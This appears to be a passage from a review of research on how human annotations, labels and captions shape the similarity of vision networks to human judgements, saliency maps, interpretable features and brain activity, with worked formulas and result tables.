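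q₁₂ = exp(s₁₂) / [exp(s₁₂) + exp(s₁₃) + exp(s₂₃)]

Suppose a network gives a lizard and a fern a similarity of 2, the lizard and a dog 1, and the dog and the fern 0. Its probabilities that each pair is the most similar are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so it picks the dog as the odd one out. If people's probabilities for the same pairs are 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, the network's errors are 0.52, −0.56 and 0.04. Training therefore moves the lizard away from the fern and towards the dog.

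*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports that a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels placed lizards near some plants and fruits, probably because of their texture, colour or background. After training on human-like similarity judgements, it placed the lizards near other animals.

### Turning a few judgements into many

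The THINGS judgements cover too few pictures to train a large network well. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained networks on them directly, accuracy at learning ImageNet classes from one example each almost always fell below its starting point. They therefore used a second network, the teacher, to extend the judgements to ImageNet:

1. They estimated from the THINGS answers how likely people are to choose each picture in a triple, so that the targets reflect human uncertainty.
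2. They took SigLIP, a network trained on images with captions, and fitted a linear map x′ = Wx + b that brings its similarities closer to these probabilities. A penalty kept the map simple, so that neighbouring images stayed close together. SigLIP's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.
3. They grouped ImageNet pictures by their new representations and drew ten million triples, each with two pictures from one group and one from another.
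4. They trained other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for these triples, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

They also asked 473 people to judge new ImageNet triples. When all three pictures came from different categories, the students originally matched the majority's choice in 35% to 57% of cases, and in 66% to 69% after training. An individual participant matched the majority of the others in 62% of cases, so the students had become better than a typical person at predicting the most common answer. The trained students were also less certain on triples that took people longer to judge.

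### How much of the improvement came from people

The students learned from SigLIP as well as from human judgements, so Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure without step 2 as a control. The students then received targets of the same form and amount, but without the THINGS judgements. The table shows the percentage of answers that match people's for ViT-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, and for DINOv2, which learned without labels.

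| Triples | ViT-B: before | ViT-B: control | ViT-B: with judgements | DINOv2: before | DINOv2: control | DINOv2: with judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS objects | 34.9 | 47.5 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 49.5 | 62.1 |
| Three different categories | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 |
| One category | 46.0 | 57.0 | 60.0 | 57.7 | 55.3 | 62.2 |

On triples from three categories, the human judgements account for about 12 points of ViT-B's 32-point gain, and the teacher's existing knowledge accounts for the rest. DINOv2's whole improvement depended on the judgements, because copying the unmodified teacher made it less like people. This control still involves human annotation, since the teacher, SigLIP, had learned from captions. Training on a few broad machine-made classes can also raise alignment, without similarity judgements.

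For some networks, most of this change came from rearranging existing features. A linear map fitted to DINOv2's final representation, with the network's weights fixed, raised agreement on THINGS from 51.2% to 60.5%, almost as much as the full procedure did. Such a map can stretch, shrink or mix directions but can't add information. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) also reports that a linear map fitted to THINGS judgements improves alignment on held-out pictures and on two datasets that used a different task. For ViT-B, a linear map raised agreement to only 45.5%, compared with 60.5% when the hidden layers could change. The later layers changed more than the earlier ones.

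Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that the students' accuracy with one labelled example of each class improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. The students also did better on tests with different subtypes from the training set, such as poodles instead of Dalmatians, and gained up to 9.5 points on a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

Most of the improvement in learning from one example also appeared in the control, which didn't use the human judgements. Adding them helped in 80 of 110 combinations, but the extra gain was small. This comparison concerns learning from few examples, so it doesn't show how much the judgements contributed to robustness. The better scores also don't show which visual features the student networks relied on.

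### Marking the parts that matter

Annotators can influence which features a network relies on more directly by marking the relevant part of an image. In the earlier example of a dog on grass, a second photograph was needed to favour ears over grass, but marking the ears in the first photograph could have the same effect.

Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) used such marks from the game ClickMe in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. In the game, a person uncovers the parts of a picture that seem most useful for recognising the object while a network tries to name it. Averaging the players' choices gives a map of how important people consider each pixel. The dataset covers 196,499 ImageNet pictures. People mostly marked parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, rather than its surroundings.

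Fel and colleagues made the network's map by calculating how much a small change in each pixel would affect the output. They measured overlap as the rank correlation between this map and the human one, divided by the agreement between groups of people. Among 84 existing networks, the best reached 38%. The most accurate network, a ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy on ImageNet, reached 22%. Overlap rose with accuracy in older networks but declined in newer ones.

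People tend to mark the centre of a picture, so it is easy to overrate a network's overlap with human maps. A single average of all the human maps, used for every image, did at least as well as half of the networks.

To increase the overlap, Fel and colleagues added a term to the usual loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + λ₂ Σ θ²

Here g is the network's map, φ is the human one, and Pᵢ shrinks both to several resolutions so that the network does not have to match every pixel. The function z puts the maps on the same scale, and the plus sign keeps only the regions of above-average importance. The last term penalises large weights.

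VGG16, ResNet50, EfficientNetB0 and a vision transformer trained with this loss were all more accurate on ImageNet than the same architectures trained only to classify. They also overlapped more with human maps than any other network in the study. The improvement held on a separate set of 200 pictures for which both players of the game were human.

This is better evidence than a similarity score that what the networks rely on has changed, because the maps measure how the pixels affect the output. But they measure this only for very small changes, and training rewarded the networks for matching these same maps. Covering the marked regions and measuring the loss of accuracy would be a stronger test. Fel and colleagues did something similar to compare people with existing networks, revealing between 1% and 100% of a picture's important pixels and asking whether it showed an animal. They also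 found the trade-off between accuracy and similarity to people in that test.

Comparing these networks with ones trained only to classify also doesn't show that the maps had to come from people. Outlines drawn by a program would direct a network away from the background, and the average map, which mostly marks the centre, might do the same. If networks trained on such maps were equally accurate, the benefit would come from knowing roughly where the object is, not which parts people find useful.

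### Closer to people with the same labels

Richer annotation may not be necessary for some of these effects. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept ordinary category labels and changed how much the network also had to learn about the images themselves. The method relies on the identity

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first term on the right measures how well the network predicts the label y from the image x, and training on it is called discriminative. The second measures the probability the network assigns to the image, and training on it is called generative. A single network can be trained on both terms. If f_y(x) is its score for class y, the softmax of the scores gives p(y | x), while p(x) is proportional to Σ exp(f_y(x)). Adding the same positive amount to every score for one image leaves its label probabilities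 unchanged but makes the image more probable.

Chang Ortega and colleagues rescaled the generative and discriminative terms to have comparable gradients, then gave them weights of α and 1 − α. At α = 0 the network learns only to predict labels, and at α = 1 the labels have no influence. The researchers trained networks with the same architecture and data at eleven values of α and compared these networks with people on six benchmarks.

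Intermediate values of α gave the best results on all six measures of alignment. The networks matched the CIFAR-10H votes most closely at α = 0.8 and the ClickMe maps most closely at α = 0.3, although they had not trained on either. The best mixed networks also followed shape rather than texture in nearly 70% of cue-conflict decisions, much more often than an ordinary ResNet-50. Both human labels and the structure of the images therefore seem to contribute to these forms of alignment.

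The best value of α is less certain, because the team chose it separately for each benchmark after seeing the results. A better match to human votes may also partly reflect lower confidence, as with mixup. For shape, Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that a generative network must learn how a whole object fits together, while a classifier can often succeed with local texture. But they cite Wolff and colleagues (2026), who found that removing fine detail from an ordinary classifier's input reproduces part of generative models' advantage. If the mixed networks gain in the same way, some of their similarity to people comes from relying less on fine detail, which researchers can achieve without new annotation.

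## Networks trained with and without human labels

Self-supervised networks differ from networks trained on labels in their loss function, and usually also in their training images or the random alterations made to those images, so comparing the two does not isolate what labels add. Researchers have gradually controlled for more of these differences, and in 2026 one group tested directly whether people can recognise the features of both kinds of network.

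### Early comparisons

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, compared 24 networks trained on ImageNet's labels with eight trained by contrastive learning. They also had human answers to the same test images. To find out whether two classifiers make mistakes on the same images, they measured error consistency:

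κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of images on which both networks are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two networks that are each right 80% of the time would match on 68% of images by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they match on 84%, κ is 0.5.

Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.32. The networks' mistakes were much more like one another's than like people's, and a supervised network's mistakes were as similar to a self-supervised network's as to another supervised network's. Most of the contrastive networks also classified by texture rather than shape. On very noisy images, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified nearly every image as a knife, and several contrastive networks classified nearly every image as a clock. Training on labels therefore can't be the only cause of these behaviors.

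To get answers from the contrastive networks, Geirhos and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of each one with ImageNet's labels. The contrastive method SimCLR was a partial exception to the similarity with supervised networks. It coped better with some kinds of noise and followed texture in only 58% to 61% of its decisions, about as often as one of the supervised networks. SimCLR's training distorts colours and blurs the images, and Geirhos and colleagues left open whether this or the loss function explained the difference.

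Similar answers can come from different hidden layers. Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with labels or with SimCLR, using three seeds for each. For every layer they made a table of the similarities between all pairs of images, subtracted the averages, and compared two tables K and L by

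CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A value of 1 means that the tables are the same apart from scale.

The two kinds of network had similar middle layers, but their last few layers diverged quickly. Over those last layers, SimCLR's representations became steadily less sensitive to cropping and recolouring, while the supervised network's matched the ten labels more closely. In both networks, a linear probe separated the classes better at each successive layer. This suggests that the middle layers of a network trained without labels already contain much of the information needed to tell the classes apart.

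The SimCLR networks trained for 1,300 passes through strongly altered images, while the supervised networks trained for 300 passes through images with milder alterations. Grigg and colleagues therefore can't attribute the divergence to the labels alone. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because later work uses newer networks and better controls.

### The loss function and the training images

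The loss function affects how closely a network's representations match human judgments, even when the labels stay the same. *Human alignment of neural network representations* compared many networks by how often they pick the same odd one out as people among three pictures from the THINGS dataset. Scores differed substantially between ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different loss functions, but were about the same for different architectures trained with the same loss function. Accuracy on ImageNet was almost unrelated to alignment (r = 0.10). Replacing label training with contrastive training could therefore change alignment through the loss function alone.

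Self-supervised methods also differ in how well they match people. SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which push the representations of different images apart, matched people better than three methods that mainly pull the representations of altered copies of one image together, although those three were more accurate on ImageNet. Networks trained to predict how an image had been rotated, or how its shuffled pieces fit together, did worst.

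The training data had a large effect too. With a linear map fitted to human judgements, the networks trained on captioned images matched people on 60% to 61.5% of new triples, out of a possible 67%, and did better than those trained on ImageNet. A very large classifier trained on JFT-3B, a private collection of images with category labels, did too. Captions aren't necessary to reach this level, and larger, more varied image collections may explain much of the gain. Size seems to stop helping beyond some point, because caption datasets ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images gave similar results.

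### The same images with and without labels

*Exploring internal representations of self-supervised networks* (Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi, 2025) compares two ResNet-18s that differ mainly in whether they used labels. Both trained on the same pictures from 50 CIFAR-100 classes, with the same random alterations. One learned to predict the class labels and the other learned without labels, using SimCLR, so their loss functions also differed.

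They tested both networks on the 50 classes neither had seen. For each class, they averaged the representations of ten pictures, then assigned every new picture to the nearer of two class averages. At their best layers, the supervised network misclassified 10% of the new pictures and SimCLR 11%. SimCLR's error rate was already 11% after the second of four convolutional stages, when the supervised network's was 18%.

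Kataoka and colleagues then used the errors to sort the 50 new classes into ten clusters and compared these with ten broad categories, such as fish and flowers. Both networks' clusters matched the categories much better than those of untrained networks did. The estimates are too rough to show which of the two did better, because 50 classes are spread over 100 possible combinations of cluster and category.

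Both networks also confused the CIFAR-10 classes much as people do. The correlation with the CIFAR-10H votes was 0.8 to 0.9 in all of SimCLR's layers. In the supervised network, it began at about 0.7 and rose to a similar level in the deeper layers. Untrained networks already had correlations of 0.5 to 0.65, so the architecture and simple visual similarity between the pictures account for a good part of the match.

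In this experiment, labels added little to the human-like arrangement of categories. But a network trained with SimSiam, another contrastive method that uses no labels, matched the broad categories much less well in its deeper layers. Both networks also benefited from someone having collected pictures of 50 distinct kinds of things.

### Matching objects without their names

Similarity scores can be high even if a network only separates broad groups such as animals and vehicles. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025), Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues used a stricter test on 27 networks and the 1,854 THINGS objects. They removed the objects' names and tried to match each object in the network to the same object in the human data using only the distances between objects.

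Suppose people place cat and dog 2 units apart, cat and truck 9, and dog and truck 8. If a network has three unnamed objects with the same distances, only one matching fits. If the network instead places both animals 8 units from the truck, the truck is still easy to find, but nothing shows which of the others is the cat. With many objects, a program searches for the matching Γ that minimises

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

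where D holds the distances between objects for people, D′ holds those for the network, and Γ_ik is the strength of the link between human object i and network object k.

The table shows approximate results for the matching with the smallest remaining difference. The first column is the ordinary correlation between human and network distances.

| Training | Correlation | Right object | Right category |
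|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (CLIP), best networks | 0.5 | 20% | 50% |
| Labels, best networks | 0.4 | 10% | over 40% |
| Contrastive, no labels | 0.4 | chance | chance (15%) |

Several other networks trained with labels or captions also scored at chance by this measure. The search often stops at a poor solution, so Takahashi and colleagues also reported the best of 500 attempts. On that best attempt, most networks trained with labels or captions matched about 10% of objects or more, compared with 1.5% for the best network trained without either.

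The contrastive and supervised ResNets were trained on the same ImageNet images. After the developers of two contrastive networks trained them further with labels, their share of correct matches rose from chance to about 10%. This is the study's best evidence that labels help to place individual objects, though the further training also changed the loss function. The test may exaggerate the size of the effect, since networks with nearly equal correlations had very different shares of correct matches.

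Clusters formed from the representations of the contrastive networks, which were trained without labels, matched human categories about as well as those from supervised networks. This agrees with the CIFAR experiment. Broad categories can emerge from images alone, but the finer arrangement of objects seems to benefit from labels or captions.

CLIP belongs with the annotated networks in such comparisons because it learns to match each image to the right caption in a batch, and people wrote the captions. A caption such as "a tabby asleep on a sofa" can carry more information than a category label, since it also describes what the animal is doing and where. But CLIP's lead can't be credited to captions alone. The CLIP networks also learned from different images, usually many more of them, and Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for differences in data and architecture.

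### Passing a forced-choice test without the answer

None of these comparisons shows whether people can recognise a network's individual features. The forced-choice tests described earlier were meant to measure this, but Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a serious flaw in them. The researchers replaced the examples that strongly activate a unit with images from the middle of its activation range, which reveal almost nothing about it. People should then have been right half the time when choosing which of two new images activates the unit more strongly.

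Participants were right on 60.0% of trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could still rule out the new image that looked more like the weakly activating examples.

The size of this advantage depends on the network, so the usual scores are hard to compare across networks. Zimmermann and colleagues reported about 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. After subtracting each network's own baseline, Colin and colleagues found that the transformer scored higher, with 27 points to the ResNet-50's 23.

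The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. One correction assumes that people understand a share k of the units and score at the baseline on the rest. For the ResNet-50, k + (1 − k) × 0.60 = 0.83, so k = 0.575. For the transformer, k is 0.569. On this assumption, the two networks' units are about equally recognisable, and the original three-point difference came from the test.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

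Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks. They applied these to six vision transformers: two supervised networks (ViT-S and the larger ViT-B), two trained on images alone (DINOv2 and DINOv3) and two trained on captioned images (CLIP and SigLIP). All except ViT-S were of about the same size. They prepared the features as follows:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's final representation of the ImageNet training images, which gave 7,680 features per network (3,840 for ViT-S).
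2. They trained a linear classifier for ImageNet's categories on top of each network, and used it to calculate how much each feature contributed to a prediction.
3. They drew one image from each of 559 broader ImageNet categories, and for every image took the three features that contributed most. They left out features that were active on more than 10% of image patches.

This gave 1,677 trials and between 545 and 1,305 different features for each network. For every feature, participants saw a synthetic image made to activate it, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it responds. In the pointing task, they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. In the describing task, they wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

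A program scored each click against the new photograph's heatmap. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and p_μ the share with a value below the heatmap's average. The score is

s = 0.5 · p / p_μ, if p < p_μ
s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

If 70% of pixels have below-average values, a click at the 94th percentile scores 0.90 and one at the 35th percentile scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of average value always scores 0.5, whether the feature responds to a small spot or half the picture.

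A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile, so its expected score is 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, or 0.40 in the example, rather than the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues call the chance level. Random clicks score lowest for features concentrated in a small area, but the networks with the most concentrated features tended to get the highest scores, so this difference in chance level can't explain their lead.

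A bigger problem could be that people who don't understand a feature click on the main object out of habit. This would raise scores most for networks whose features respond to the main object, which is probably more common after training on labels that name it. Researchers could measure how much of each score comes from this habit by showing people examples from a different feature.

A program used a CLIP model to measure the descriptions' plausibility, meaning how well the text matches the relevant parts of the nine photographs. Unrelated text and images score about 0.19. Agreement is how similar in meaning different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

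| Network | Training | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

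ViT-B scored significantly higher than all four networks trained without category labels on pointing, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating them and agreed least about what they were. Asking people whether a feature makes sense to them therefore doesn't reliably show whether they can locate it or agree on what it is.

Several checks support the general pattern. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each network and kept only the features that appeared in both autoencoders, which changed the pointing scores by at most 3.3 points. Six other models that compare text with images gave similar plausibility results.

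The size of the gap is less certain. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps made by a different method, ViT-B fell to 73.8, DINOv3 to 72.4 and CLIP to 72.2. ViT-B's lead over the best networks without category labels shrank from about 6 points to less than 2, and ViT-S, at 69.2, dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

### Which networks have recognisable features

To find out what recognisable features depend on, Colin and colleagues compared the six networks' scores with other properties of the networks. One was locality, the degree to which a feature's response is concentrated in a small part of the image:

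H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

Here x is the vector of the heatmap's n values, ‖x‖₁ is their sum and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a heatmap of four pixels, H is 1 if only one pixel is active, 0.59 if two are equally active and 0 if all four are equally active.

Locality correlated with pointing (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). A concentrated response gives people something definite to look at, so they don't have to work out what several regions have in common, as they do with a diffuse one. The correlation with pointing could come partly from the method, because both measures depend on the same kind of heatmap. Agreement between descriptions doesn't have this problem, though the people who wrote them had also seen heatmaps.

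The other good predictor was coarse human alignment, measured by odd-one-out judgements for different THINGS objects. It had a correlation of 0.84 with pointing and 0.85 with both plausibility and agreement. On another set of coarse judgements, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.71 and not statistically significant. Alignment with people on finer visual differences did not predict recognisability, and neither did using the same parts of an image as people do.

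Six networks are very few for such an analysis. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a shorter account by Colin, Oliver and Serre, lists the scores for each network. The ordinary correlation between those scores matches the figure of 0.84, but the correlation between the two rankings is only 0.77. With six networks, a rank correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, arises by chance about one time in ten.

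The alignment scores also vary between studies. In these data, ViT-B matched people on 50.6% of THINGS triples and DINOv2 on 41.9%. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found the opposite order before they trained their networks on similarity judgements, with 34.9% for a ViT-B and 51.2% for DINOv2. The two groups may have used different versions of the networks or different layers. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the link between coarse alignment and recognisable features is only a promising hypothesis. Giving people the pointing task for Mehta and Bonner's coarse-label networks would be a good test of it.

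ImageNet accuracy had a non-significant correlation of −0.48 with pointing. Colin and colleagues conclude that ability and recognisability are independent, but their data can't rule out a moderate trade-off, since one measure of performance, the ability to divide a scene into its parts, had a correlation of −0.77 with plausibility.

### Whether labels explain the gap

Colin and colleagues do not attribute the gap to the labels. It appears both in networks trained on images alone and in networks trained with captions, so they conclude that neither kind of training signal is the cause. All four networks were trained very broadly for general use, and they suggest that such networks perform well partly because they develop "superhuman" features, which help with many tasks but make little sense to people. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, which Colin and colleagues think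 is why it scores so much better than DINOv2.

The scores support part of this account. The caption networks, CLIP and SigLIP, have an average pointing score of 75.6, and the two DINO networks, which were trained without human annotation, average 75.3. If human annotation of any kind made features recognisable, CLIP and SigLIP should have scored higher than the DINO networks. The two caption networks differ from each other by 8.3 points and the two DINO networks by 8.6. Both differences are larger than ViT-B's lead over CLIP, so something other than the presence of annotation has a large effect.

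But category labels could still matter, because each one names a kind of object, whereas a caption can mention anything in a picture. Training on category labels may therefore favour features that correspond to objects and their parts, which are easy to point to and name. The results fit this explanation, since the two networks trained on category labels had the highest scores on pointing, plausibility and agreement. They fit the broad-training explanation equally well, because no network in the study had both broad training and category labels.

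The networks also trained on very different images. DINOv3 trained on 1.7 billion, including street views and a wide range of web pictures. A smaller collection of pictures that each show one clear object might lead to more recognisable features, with or without labels.

The selection of features may have favoured the supervised networks as well. Colin and colleagues chose the features that mattered most for ImageNet's categories, and the supervised networks had been trained to recognise categories of objects. A supervised network may have one clear feature for "turtle", while a network trained for other purposes may combine several vaguer ones. The second network's features for depth or layout, for example, might be easy to recognise but would seldom appear in the test. Selecting features this way makes sense for comparing how the networks classify objects, but the scores don't describe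 all of their features.

To isolate the effect of labels, researchers could give people the pointing task for networks with the same architecture and training images, some trained with labels and some without. It would require less computation to train one copy of DINOv3 further on category labels and another on the same images without labels. If the first copy scored well above the second, the labels would be a likely cause.

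A comparison in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) suggests that labels might increase the number of units that distinguish some kinds of object. The paper measured how well single units in DINOv2, which was trained without labels, and a supervised ViT-Base distinguish 12 broad kinds of ImageNet object. It used AUC, the probability that a unit is more active for a random picture of the right kind than for a random other picture, where 0.5 is chance. For primates, the supervised network had 107 units above 0.70 and DINOv2 had 30. For dogs, the numbers were 8 and 0. Yet the best single unit was slightly better in DINOv2 for primates (0.82 against 0.81), furniture and food.

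The paper concludes that training on labels strengthens this organisation but does not create it. That is plausible, since DINOv2 had such units without any category labels. But the two networks had learned from different images, so labels may not be the reason the supervised network had more of these units.

### Brain-like structure without labels

Studies comparing networks with the brain also find that some human-like structure develops without labels. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, trained eight versions of DINOv3 from scratch, varying their size, the length of their training and the type of training image. They compared the networks with brain scans of eight people and magnetic recordings of brain activity from four others, all looking at photographs. For each network, they fitted a linear map from its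 activity to the brain's and measured the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity for photographs not used in the fitting.

In the largest network, the average correlation across brain locations rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after, and reached 0.45 at the best location. The average reached half its final value after about 2% of training. The match with early visual areas developed first, and the match with regions at the front of the brain took much longer. Larger networks did slightly better, with scores from 0.096 for the smallest to 0.107 for the second largest.

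Seven other networks, including supervised ones and ones trained with captions, reached similar scores. By this measure, labels are neither necessary nor clearly helpful. But a linear map can amplify features that are weak in the network, so people might not recognise the individual features of a network that matches the brain well.

Raugel and colleagues trained one network on ordinary photographs, one on satellite pictures and one on microscope pictures of cells. The three networks had the same architecture, loss function and number of training steps, and each used 10 million images. All three became more brain-like with training, which suggests that some useful visual features are common to very different kinds of image. The network trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain best in every region they examined.

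None of these networks had labels, so the difference must come from the choice of images. The ordinary photographs came from a collection that included ImageNet and that people had moderated and reduced from 17 billion images to 1.7 billion. Lao warns that researchers can mistake the effects of such selection for a result of the learning method alone.

Some of the advantage may also come from the test images, which showed everyday scenes and objects and so were much closer to ordinary photographs than to satellite pictures or cells. Raugel and colleagues suggest recording brain activity while people look at less familiar kinds of image. If the network trained on satellite pictures matched the brain best when people looked at satellite pictures, the similarity between training and test images would explain at least part of the difference.
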